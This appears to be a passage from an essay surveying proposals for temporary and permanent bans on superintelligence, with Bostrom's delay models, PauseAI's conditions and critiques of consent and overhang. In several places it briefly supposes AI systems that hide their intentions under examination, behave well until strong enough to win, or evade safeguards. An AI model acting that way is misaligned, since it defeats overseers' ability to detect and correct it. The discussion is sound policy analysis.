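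They write in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable. But they worry that when people of present intelligence believe they have solved it, the belief is poor evidence that they have. A confident consensus among today's scientists would therefore not reassure them.

The proposed treaty has unlimited duration, but Article XV would let a country withdraw with twelve months' notice if it first handed over or disabled its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence. The article sets no condition for ending the ban. A note beneath it cites GATT, the 1947 trade agreement that governments superseded in 1994, as an example of a treaty of unlimited duration that ended.

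Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the ban to last forever, and don't think it could. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they predict that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that some rogue group would evade the rules. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level forever would take draconian control of people's thoughts and activities, and they would oppose doing so even without such control. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Their objection is to building them too early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from their institute, suggests the same in its title. So they share Bostrom's goal but disagree with him about how long to wait.

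Their solution is to use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. They imagine researchers clear-headed enough to expect an engineering project to finish on time and under budget only when it really would. These researchers might get superintelligence right on the first attempt. Even if they couldn't, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that they might lower the risk by designing better treaties and institutions.

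Human enhancement would probably take a long time. If it worked only on embryos and the first enhanced children were born in 2040, few of them would be doing research before about 2065. It would also replace one controversial technology with another. Barnett used public fear of editing heritable genes as a model for how an AI ban might arise, and governments frightened enough to forbid superintelligence might forbid enhanced humans too. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can imagine other routes, but if governments blocked this one, the ban they propose would no longer end as planned.

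They also respond to the concern that people would die waiting for cures, arguing that superintelligence would kill the same people anyway, that medical research and narrow AI can continue during a ban, and that the dying could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. Nobody has ever been revived this way. Their other arguments depend on their belief that extinction is very likely, and would not persuade someone who put the risk at 5%.

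### Bans that end when conditions are met

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 has much wider support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that governments should not lift "before" there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. This makes the conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. Someone who wants a permanent ban can therefore sign without contradiction, and so can someone who hopes to build superintelligence in fifteen years. This vagueness helps explain why the coalition is so broad, but its members might disagree once the conditions looked close to being met. The statement also doesn't specify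 who would judge whether a consensus exists.

The ban would also continue if only one of the two conditions were met, for example if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but voters still feared for their jobs. The ban's supporters would presumably consider that democratic, while Barnett would say the pause had been hijacked.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would draw the line earlier. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. A chess program has only the intelligence, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision lacks the autonomy. He wants governments to prevent the full combination by capping the computing power developers can use to train and run AI, and by making developers strictly liable for harm from systems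 that come close to that combination. Developers could still build powerful systems that people can control, which he calls Tool AI, for medicine, science and education.

His proposal would therefore prohibit AGI, while the Statement covers only superintelligence. His ban would also be harder to end. Aguirre accepts that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, but only after it has the scientific understanding and capacity to govern them, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately decides to do so. No existing institution could make that decision. Solving alignment would not be enough for him either, because he thinks many of the dangers would remain, such as the concentration of power and war between states racing for an advantage.

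Aguirre is confident that Tool AI can deliver most of what people hope for from AGI. But some of the most useful work, such as running a long research programme without supervision, seems to need autonomy, generality and intelligence together, so a rule against combining them would prevent some of that work.

His later demands are more limited. In a 2026 statement, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, he called for criminal liability for executives, a halt to AI that improves itself, and licences that require companies to guarantee their systems are safe and controllable before developing them. None of these is formally a permanent ban, but the licences would amount to a ban if no company could honestly give that guarantee.

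### People who want a ban that never ends

Few writers call for a ban that would stay in place under all conditions. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an essay in Truthdig, does, and it says the campaign group Stop AI has argued for the same thing. The essay gives two reasons for such a ban.

One argument for a permanent ban, made in Truthdig, is that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. The article quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. A system that keeps learning and rewriting its own code would need a guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last, indefinitely. The comparison proves little, because physics has laws that rule out perpetual motion and Truthdig cites no comparable result for software.

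The other reason would apply even if superintelligence were perfectly controlled. The essayist thinks people like Yudkowsky would use it to replace our species with digital or enhanced successors, and considers that a form of extinction. Yudkowsky has said he would give up humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy their existence, though he doesn't believe we face that choice. The essayist accuses him and Soares of hiding such hopes from readers of their book. The charge seems overstated, since the book's website says that never building smarter minds would be a tragedy.

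This second reason rests on values, so progress in safety research could not resolve it. But it would justify a permanent ban only if controlled superintelligence would inevitably lead to replacement. People could instead use superintelligence to cure diseases and forbid its other uses.

Other campaigners leave the question open. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti (2026) calls for a worldwide prohibition and names no condition for lifting it. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that no technical solution is in sight, and that even if a scientist found one, another company or country could rush ahead without it. That second problem would last until every developer used the solution. On this argument, governments would need strict control of superintelligence long after somebody had learned to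 build it safely, but it could still eventually be built.

Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, only wants people to be able to discuss not building AGI "right now, or maybe ever". He thinks a pause on all frontier development is infeasible for now and not quite warranted. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that some people endorse a permanent ban and treats them as allies of those who think no ban can be permanent. Campaigners for a permanent ban are therefore a minority in a much larger coalition, but they may have a lot of influence if the others stop paying attention after the coalition wins.

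The arguments for a ban that rest on the risk of human extinction all fail if that risk isn't real. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about it, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). For him, even a short ban to prevent extinction would go too far. His view doesn't answer people who oppose superintelligence because of what its owners would do with it.

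### What if nobody can meet the condition?

A safety condition that nobody can ever meet turns a temporary ban into a permanent one, whatever legislators intended. Critics can make this objection to the Statement, to Aguirre's licences and perhaps to Yudkowsky and Soares.

Supporters can reasonably reply that if nobody can meet the condition because superintelligence really is uncontrollable, the ban has prevented a catastrophe and should continue. The objection is much stronger if superintelligence would be safe but nobody can prove it. Developers can test weaker systems, but they can't test a superintelligence without building one, and a cautious scientist can always ask for more evidence. Humanity could then lose most of its potential because of a ban on something that was no longer dangerous.

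How likely this is depends on the standard of proof. "Broad consensus" doesn't have to mean unanimity, but LeCun and Yudkowsky have watched the same technology develop and reached almost opposite conclusions, so agreement may not come quickly. A law could reduce the problem by specifying which tests count and who judges them, or by requiring legislators to vote again every few years.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, give a reason to think that a strict safety condition cannot be met if people must oversee powerful AI for thousands of years. They argue that every safeguard, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, sometimes fails. As AI becomes more powerful, old safeguards will stop working, and new dangers will sometimes arrive faster than new protections. Small risks add up over time, so a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years would require keeping the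 average risk of a fatal failure to about one in 10,000 per year. The argument is weaker if the failures are closely linked, or if the risk falls quickly once people have learned to build safe systems.

### The cultural plateau

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban research into extremely powerful AI, a scenario they call a cultural plateau. Powerful AI might have no goal that leads it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that does.

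A cultural plateau has to last thousands of years, so it is close to a permanent ban. The mildest version would allow present systems and forbid anything stronger. The paper gives the example of allowing current AI but not AGI, and raises the concern that this line would be fuzzy. It is fuzzier now that some experts think AGI has arrived. A stricter version would outlaw all machine learning, and the strictest would outlaw artificial computation, for example by banning programming languages.

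They raise three objections to their own scenario:

- People don't agree that AI threatens their existence, and without agreement it is hard to see why they would ban it.
- The benefits are tempting, and the temptation grows as people build AI into their work and private lives.
- Even if everyone agreed about the danger, each developer could collect the rewards of continuing while the whole world shared the risk.

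In a comment on Sharpe's essay, Barnett disputes the third objection. He argues that extinction would kill the developers and investors too, and that the benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would spread widely. He concludes that companies keep developing AI because they estimate the risk differently, not because they are stuck in a tragedy of the commons. If he is right, better evidence of danger could produce a ban without elaborate inspections. But a chief executive who weighs only the danger to his own life and fortune ignores about eight billion other lives, and being first brings money and power that others don't get. Companies probably keep going partly for both reasons.

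The paper gives no estimate of how likely a cultural plateau is. It assigns estimates to imaginary characters to show how the chance of survival depends on each of the four possibilities. Each estimate assumes that the earlier possibilities have failed. The fourth column below follows from the second and third.

| Character | Progress stalls by itself | Ban succeeds if progress doesn't stall | Overall chance that a ban saves humanity | AI destroys humanity |
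|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 9% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 18% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 9% | 65.6% |

Ruling out a ban would raise the cultural plateau fan's chance of destruction from about 48% to 68%. Cappelen and colleagues don endorse any of the characters, but they reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5% or so. Even the pessimist's 10% for a ban may be too high, since Cappelen and colleagues admit that no technology ban they discuss has lasted anything like a thousand years. Their point that small risks accumulate also applies to bans. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would probably be gone within seventy years.

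Cappelen and colleagues count a world with a permanent ban as a success, while Bostrom might count it as an existential catastrophe. They don't necessarily disagree about the facts, because the paper's definition of "existential risk" covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but not the loss of future potential.

### Accidents or lost jobs

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that, despite the three objections, governments might ban AI after long public reflection, as they abolished slavery, or because rulers feared that AI would disrupt an order that favours them. They add that AI systems might even persuade people to stop, but they pay most attention to accidents. An accident is more likely to cause a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not have prevented it with a small change. But larger accidents are rarer, and one that killed everyone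 could not lead to a ban.

They therefore conclude, uncomfortably, that safety research could backfire by preventing an accident that would have led to a ban. For example, a safeguard might stop an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system evades the safeguard and kills everyone. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned AI in time. The paper recommends more work on turning accidents into bans, though it doesn't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. Aguirre wants both liability after the event and licences beforehand, but the paper suggests that supporters of this strategy may have reason to prefer liability, because licences prevent more accidents.

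In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred reply that they doubt it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, and a nearly fatal one may come too late. The most dangerous systems might behave well until they were strong enough to win, so there might be no warning. Some warnings have come since, but the break-in at Hugging Face led only to brief pauses.

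Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs, because mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch and would bring in unions and small businesses that ignore arguments about extinction. Unions might also be able to organise across borders. The job losses would have to come quickly. If they are gradual, some workers find new jobs, others blame themselves, and governments can calm the rest with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that in the short run this may mean speeding up automation and opposing measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

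They regard this plan as ethically dubious but better than exploiting accidents, since society already lets firms replace workers with machines. They also list ways it could go wrong. Unemployed experts might turn to terrorism, angry voters might elect authoritarians who refuse to cooperate with other countries, and instability could raise the risk of nuclear war. People who had encouraged automation would also make poor leaders of a movement against it, so the plan would need one group to speed AI up and another to organise the opposition. It could fail if the public found out, which is more likely now that it has been published in a journal.

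Dangerous AI might also arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors won't pay for ever larger models unless companies keep selling products, so job automation should come first. That was reasonable to expect, but companies now use their best models to speed up their own research. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, AI could replace the best AI researchers while most other people still have jobs.

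The plan also conflicts with Sterri and Skjelbred's own goal. They use "ban" to include temporary moratoria, and say that reliably safe AI would be much better than a blanket ban. But safe AI would not satisfy workers who want to keep their jobs, which is Barnett's worry about hijacked pauses. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that a labour movement might stigmatise or forbid alignment research because it could lead to the systems that replace workers, but they hope that unions would learn to tell it apart from work on making AI more capable. Even then, the unions would have to agree to end the ban, and Sterri and Skjelbred give them little reason to do so beyond the hope that advanced AI might by then no longer cause mass unemployment.

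## When a ban would cost more than it saves

Any delay to advanced AI has harms as well as benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, and if safe superintelligence could have cured some of them, more people die while we wait for it. Bostrom weighs the two in his 2026 paper to work out how long a delay is worthwhile. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He thinks comparing it to Russian roulette, as others have, is misleading because a person who declines to play is safe.

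His models count only the interests of people who already exist, a form of person-affecting view. They also treat superintelligence as launching on a single day, although he accepts that the real process may be gradual.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left without it. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

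Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

On this calculation, a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone is better than a permanent ban, because it gives 140 expected years instead of 40. Few people would take that gamble. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and he later adjusts for this by making each extra year count for less than the one before. But with the typical degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics, the threshold falls only to about 93%.

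### How long to wait

People also have the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's second model assumes that safety research cuts the risk by the same fraction every year, and finds the delay that gives people alive today the longest expected lives:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

- t* is the best delay in years.
- p0 is the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers launched it today.
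- r is the rate at which research lowers that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm.
- m0 is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m1 is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

The formula comes from comparing the gains and losses of waiting slightly longer. Suppose the risk has fallen to p. Another year of research lowers it by about r × p, and people get a year of ordinary life, which is worth m1 as a fraction of the 1,400 years. But a fraction m0 of the population dies during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The gains and losses are equal when p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), and t* is the time it takes for the risk to fall to that level.

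If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. The best time to launch would be after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. That is still slightly higher than the one-in-six chance of dying in Russian roulette. Launching today would give people 700 expected years, and waiting 9.4 years would give them about 910, although about a fifth of them would die during the wait.

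If the risk starts at 10%, the expression in brackets is 0.1 × 0.1304/0.0243, or about 0.54. That is below 1, so the best choice is to launch immediately. The same is true of any starting risk below about 19% at this rate of progress.

Bostrom gives the best delay for many other combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
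| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Delays are short when safety research is fast, because it soon makes AI safe enough. They are often zero when research is very slow, because people would die waiting while safety barely improved. Delays are long when research moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is extreme.

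Old and young people have conflicting interests, which the averages don't show. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with ten years left to live, but nearly thirteen years for someone with sixty. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a government that gave priority to the worst off would therefore delay less.

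### Why the best time to pause may be late

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists but before its developers deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In a more detailed model, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months after AGI arrives, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% from then on.

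He works out the best pause for eight versions of this schedule and seven levels of initial risk. The longest of the 56 results is 6.3 years, and many are between four and sixteen months. But the rates of progress in the schedule are guesses, and they largely determine the answer. The maximum is 6.3 years because that is when progress drops to 2%. If alignment turned out to need twenty years of steady work on a finished system, the best pause would be much longer.

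A pause of fixed length also can't be adjusted to what researchers learn during it. Bostrom therefore models a case where nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and where each safety test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. This is an argument for a conditional pause rather than a permanent ban, which would rule out a launch whatever the tests showed. It holds only if the people in charge would act on good results as well as bad ones.

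### When never launching is best

Under the basic assumptions, never launching AGI is the best choice only if the risk is above 97% and research does nothing to lower it. If research lowers the risk, even slowly, launching eventually becomes worthwhile.

This changes if people care less about years further away, which economists model with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the last centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to about 44%. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects no progress in lowering it should then prefer a permanent ban.

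Discounting can also produce extremely long delays. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by only 0.1% a year, Bostrom calculates a delay of 142 years if the starting risk is 50% and 825 years if it is 99%. Delays this long are close to permanent bans in a model that counts only existing people. At the assumed death rate, fewer than ten of today's eight billion people would still be alive after 825 years.

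The long ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want also does well in this model if their estimate of the risk is right. Suppose governments wait 40 years for researchers with enhanced intelligence, who then cut the risk to 10%. With no discounting, people alive today would live about 490 years on average. Launching now would give them an average of only 14 years if the risk is 99%, but 700 if it is 50%. Waiting is better for them if today's risk is above about 65%, so the two sides could agree to count only people alive today and still disagree about the ban, just because they disagree about the facts.

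### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and assumed that about 10 billion people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose the potential for more than 10 trillion lives.

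Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion-year horizon. On that horizon, a fifty-year pause would take up 0.000005% of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than 0.000005 percentage points.

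A permanent ban, unlike a long pause, could itself be an existential catastrophe. If people could never settle other stars without AGI, we would lose almost as much from a permanent ban as from extinction. In that case, even a one-in-a-million chance of a fifty-year pause becoming permanent would mean twenty times as much expected harm as the fifty-year delay itself. People who take this view can accept a very long pause, but they should care a great deal about whether it ends.

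The 2026 paper is consistent with the earlier one. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who counted only existing people would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed.

### How much risk of permanence a pause can bear

A pause that makes AI safer may still be a mistake if it is too likely to become permanent. The simple calculation below, which is not Bostrom's, illustrates how high the chance of permanence can be before a pause becomes a mistake.

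Give a future with safe AGI a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let b be the value of a world that never builds AGI. The risk of catastrophe is p0 without a pause and p1 after one, and q is the chance that the pause never ends. The expected values are

Without a pause: 1 − p0

With a pause: q × b + (1 − q) × (1 − p1)

These are equal when

q* = (p0 − p1)/(1 − p1 − b)

The pause is worth having if its chance of becoming permanent is below a threshold, q*. Suppose the pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. If a world without AGI is worth nothing compared with success, q* is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If it is worth half as much as success, q* is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

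| Effect of the pause on the risk | q* if b = 0 | q* if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 19% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 20% to 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% to 19% | 38% | 100% |

A pause is worth a high risk of permanence if it removes most of a large danger, but only a low risk if it barely improves safety. In the bottom right cell, even a pause certain to be permanent would be no worse than going ahead. This is true whenever b is at least 1 − p0. The 97% threshold comes from the same rule, with b equal to 40/1,400.

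Most of the difficulty is in choosing b. It depends on how much people could achieve with slower science and narrow AI, and on how long they would survive, since other dangerous technologies might destroy a civilisation that had no AGI to protect it. It also depends on taste, since one person may think a million years of peaceful life on Earth would be nearly as good as settling the galaxy, while another may think it a pitiful waste.

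The formula leaves out the harm done by a temporary pause, which is reasonable only for someone who counts future generations. With Bostrom's figures for life expectancy, a pause that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would have to end within about five years to benefit people alive today, even if it had no chance of becoming permanent.

It also treats every catastrophe as equivalent to extinction. Some could be worse, for instance if a cruel AI or a dictator kept people alive and miserable. If catastrophes were on average as bad as success is good, the 11% in the example would rise to 25%. People who worry about fates worse than extinction should therefore accept a greater risk that a ban becomes permanent.

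### Häggström's objection about consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that launching superintelligence would be the most momentous act in history, and that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, explains why he doesn't ask for every person's consent to superintelligence. Each patient can refuse medical treatment, but if each person on Earth could refuse superintelligence, a single refusal would amount to a ban. He thinks a similar rule would have stopped most technological progress in the past. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

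Häggström's own analogy is a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would say no. Häggström acknowledges that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. If Bostrom is right about what AI could cure, surgery better reflects the harm of waiting. But a surgeon needs the patient's permission just as the driver needs the passengers', so changing the analogy doesn't answer the complaint.

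Jan Kulveit made a similar point in a comment on the paper. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the trade-offs to inform it. He added that the processes that decide the outcome for AI will probably not be ideal or fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to nudge them.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who should act on it. A ban also raises problems of consent, since a majority of healthy voters could keep it in place while people with fatal diseases wanted to take the risk. If a majority never agreed to a launch, Häggström's condition would lead to a permanent ban, which he might consider the right result.

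He also believes that the calculation ignores what people want. He expects that ordinary people would think it crazy to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who isn't opposed to AI, says he would accept only a 2% risk of extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

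### Should people who don't exist yet count?

The most common criticism of the 2026 paper is that it counts only existing people. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on any slim hope of immortality, and that we would probably not be here if they had.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't think this view is correct, all things considered. He sees it as one element of a more complicated ethics, or one faction in a "moral parliament", and thinks it is worth knowing what each faction would want. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist. For example, they run up large debts that future taxpayers will have to repay.

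The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. A politician who heard that everyone on Earth had become infertile would consider it a catastrophe, even if everybody now alive went on to live happily. This seems right, and it means that a pure person-affecting view poorly describes what most people want.

Adding some concern for the future can lengthen the best delay by decades. In the earlier case of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life, whenever the launch happens. The best delay then rises from 9.4 years to about 17. If they value survival ten times as much, the best delay rises to about 39 years. A permanent ban isn't best in either case, because humanity gets the benefit only if it eventually launches AGI.

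Häggström and Kulveit also accuse the paper of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from assumptions Bostrom doesn't fully endorse. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that people might well quote the paper this way. He draws no policy conclusions from it, partly because it assumes that somebody can control the timing and leaves out the many ways a real pause could go wrong.

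### What if superintelligence doesn't extend life?

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing, or how soon a treatment would reach everyone. Bostrom considers a life expectancy of 1,400 years a cautious estimate, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or let people upload their minds to computers. But medicine might achieve much less than he assumes. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk for launching superintelligence now instead of never would fall from 97% to 33%.

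The best delay also gets longer if people would live for less time after a successful launch. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, it rises from 9.4 years to 11.2 if they would live another 200 years, and to 19.5 if they would live another 60. With a 10% risk, the best delay is zero in the basic model but about four years if people would live another 60. The case for speed therefore depends on a large extension of life, though one far shorter than 1,400 years would be enough.

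Medical progress without AGI would also reduce the harm from delaying AGI. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then want to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most would expect to live long enough to benefit. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI is several decades away. If AGI arrives in the next few years, ordinary medicine probably won't have improved enough to affect the decision.

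### Which disagreements are about values

Evidence could in principle settle how dangerous superintelligence is, how fast research lowers the danger, how much longer people would live, and how often pauses become permanent. The rate of safety progress may be the most neglected of these. It strongly affects how long a delay is best, and Bostrom's tables cover rates from 0% to 99% a year because nobody has a good estimate.

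How long a temporary delay should last depends heavily on value judgments that evidence can't settle: how much future generations matter, how heavily to discount later years, what gamble is worth taking for a longer life, and whose consent developers need. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years for someone who counts only people alive now. It is about 170 years for someone who counts everyone who might live over the next billion years, because they would wait until the risk fell to about one in 100 million.

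A world without AGI is worth about 3% as much as one where AGI goes well if we count the expected lifespans of existing people, and may be worth close to nothing by comparison if we count all the people who could live around other stars. Someone who holds either view and thinks researchers can make superintelligence reasonably safe should regard a permanent ban as a disaster. The exceptions are people who discount the future heavily and expect no progress on safety, and people who think a world without AGI would be nearly as good. Someone who thinks it would be 80% as good should prefer a permanent ban to launching now whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 20%.

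## Why a temporary pause might never be lifted

Suppose governments pause frontier AI, the pause works, and the people who adopted it intend it to end. Besides the de facto permanent ban Bostrom warns about, governments could keep extending the pause without formally making it permanent.

Either outcome requires more than a long pause. If a pause has a 10% chance each year of ending, the chance that it lasts a century is about one in 38,000. But if that yearly chance starts at 10% and halves every decade, the chance that the pause never ends is about 13%. These figures are invented, but they show that a pause becomes permanent only if it gets harder to end as it gets older.

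### Waiting for proof that AI is safe

A pause could last indefinitely if the law required developers to prove that AI was safe before they resumed. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett writes that the main worry is AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could meet a strict standard of proof for decades, or perhaps centuries, without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside models. As of June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought companies' alignment plans might work, but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI advanced from human level to superintelligence (interview summarised in Reed, 2026).

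Testing alone would probably not provide the proof. Bostrom's model assumes that a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. In that model, tests can identify a clearly terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. On the same assumption, a system would have to pass about 300 independent tests in a row to give 95% confidence that its risk was below 1%, and about 30,000 to give the same confidence that it was below one in 10,000.

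In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI responds to Bostrom's fear of a lasting taboo by proposing to state clearly, in advance, when development should resume. But it gives two different conditions. One is a "good enough consensus" that developers know how to align AI of any power and have the systems to do it carefully and democratically. The other is that building "provably safe" AI has become possible. A proof might never come, even if strong but imperfect evidence were enough for scientists to reach a consensus. PauseAI also expects politicians to change whatever it proposes, so they might adopt the pause and leave out the conditions for ending it.

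Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and wants governments to be able to restrain AI, warns against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus, because waiting is also dangerous. He assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that threats other than AI carry a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

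This suggests a more practical test, which is whether another year of waiting would still reduce the risk enough to justify the delay. A pause could then end without proof that AI is safe. Taken literally, though, the test would also favour a launch if safety research stalled while the risk was still 40%, and few supporters of a pause would accept that.

### A bigger jump every year

A pause can also become more dangerous to lift the longer it lasts. Chips and training methods may keep improving while nobody uses them to train frontier models. This would create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or methods that allows a sudden jump in AI when the pause ends. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose's calculation that the performance of AI chips for a given price doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, developers would get 16 times as much computing power for their money after a ten-year pause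 and 256 times as much after twenty years.

Barnett expects people to see the jump coming and to extend the pause, or to lift it only very slowly. A government that would have accepted a slightly better model in the first year might refuse a 256-fold leap in the twentieth year, even if safety research had gone well.

PauseAI wants the pause to cover research on chips and algorithms too, though it admits that algorithms are harder to police. Governments could also lift the pause in steps. For example, regulators might let developers double the computing power they use each year. Developers would then take about thirteen years to work through a 256-fold overhang, because chips would keep improving in the meantime. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause followed by a return to the race, and would prefer safety standards that developers have to meet at each new level of capability.

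An overhang also makes a pause easier to break. As AGI becomes cheaper to build, more people can build it in secret. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause holds until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it any longer. So an overhang is more likely to make a pause end late and chaotically than to make it permanent.

### Putting it off until next year

People might also sincerely intend to end a pause and never get round to it. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who decides to go in but hesitates because the water is cold. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the next few moments far more steeply than the distant future, explains this behaviour better than a constant discount rate, which would have to be around 50% a minute.

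Suppose launching AGI has a downside of 10, which people feel on launch day, and a benefit of 15, which comes later. They count everything after today at half its value.

Launch today: −10 + 7.5 = −2.5

Launch next year: −5 + 7.5 = +2.5

They decide to launch next year, and mean it. When next year comes the sums are the same, so they postpone again.

Bostrom adds that a pause can keep being extended even if nobody is inconsistent. The people who control the launch of AGI are usually neither very old nor very sick, so it may suit them to wait for decades. By then, others who are about as old as they were at the start will have taken over, and may have their own reasons to wait.

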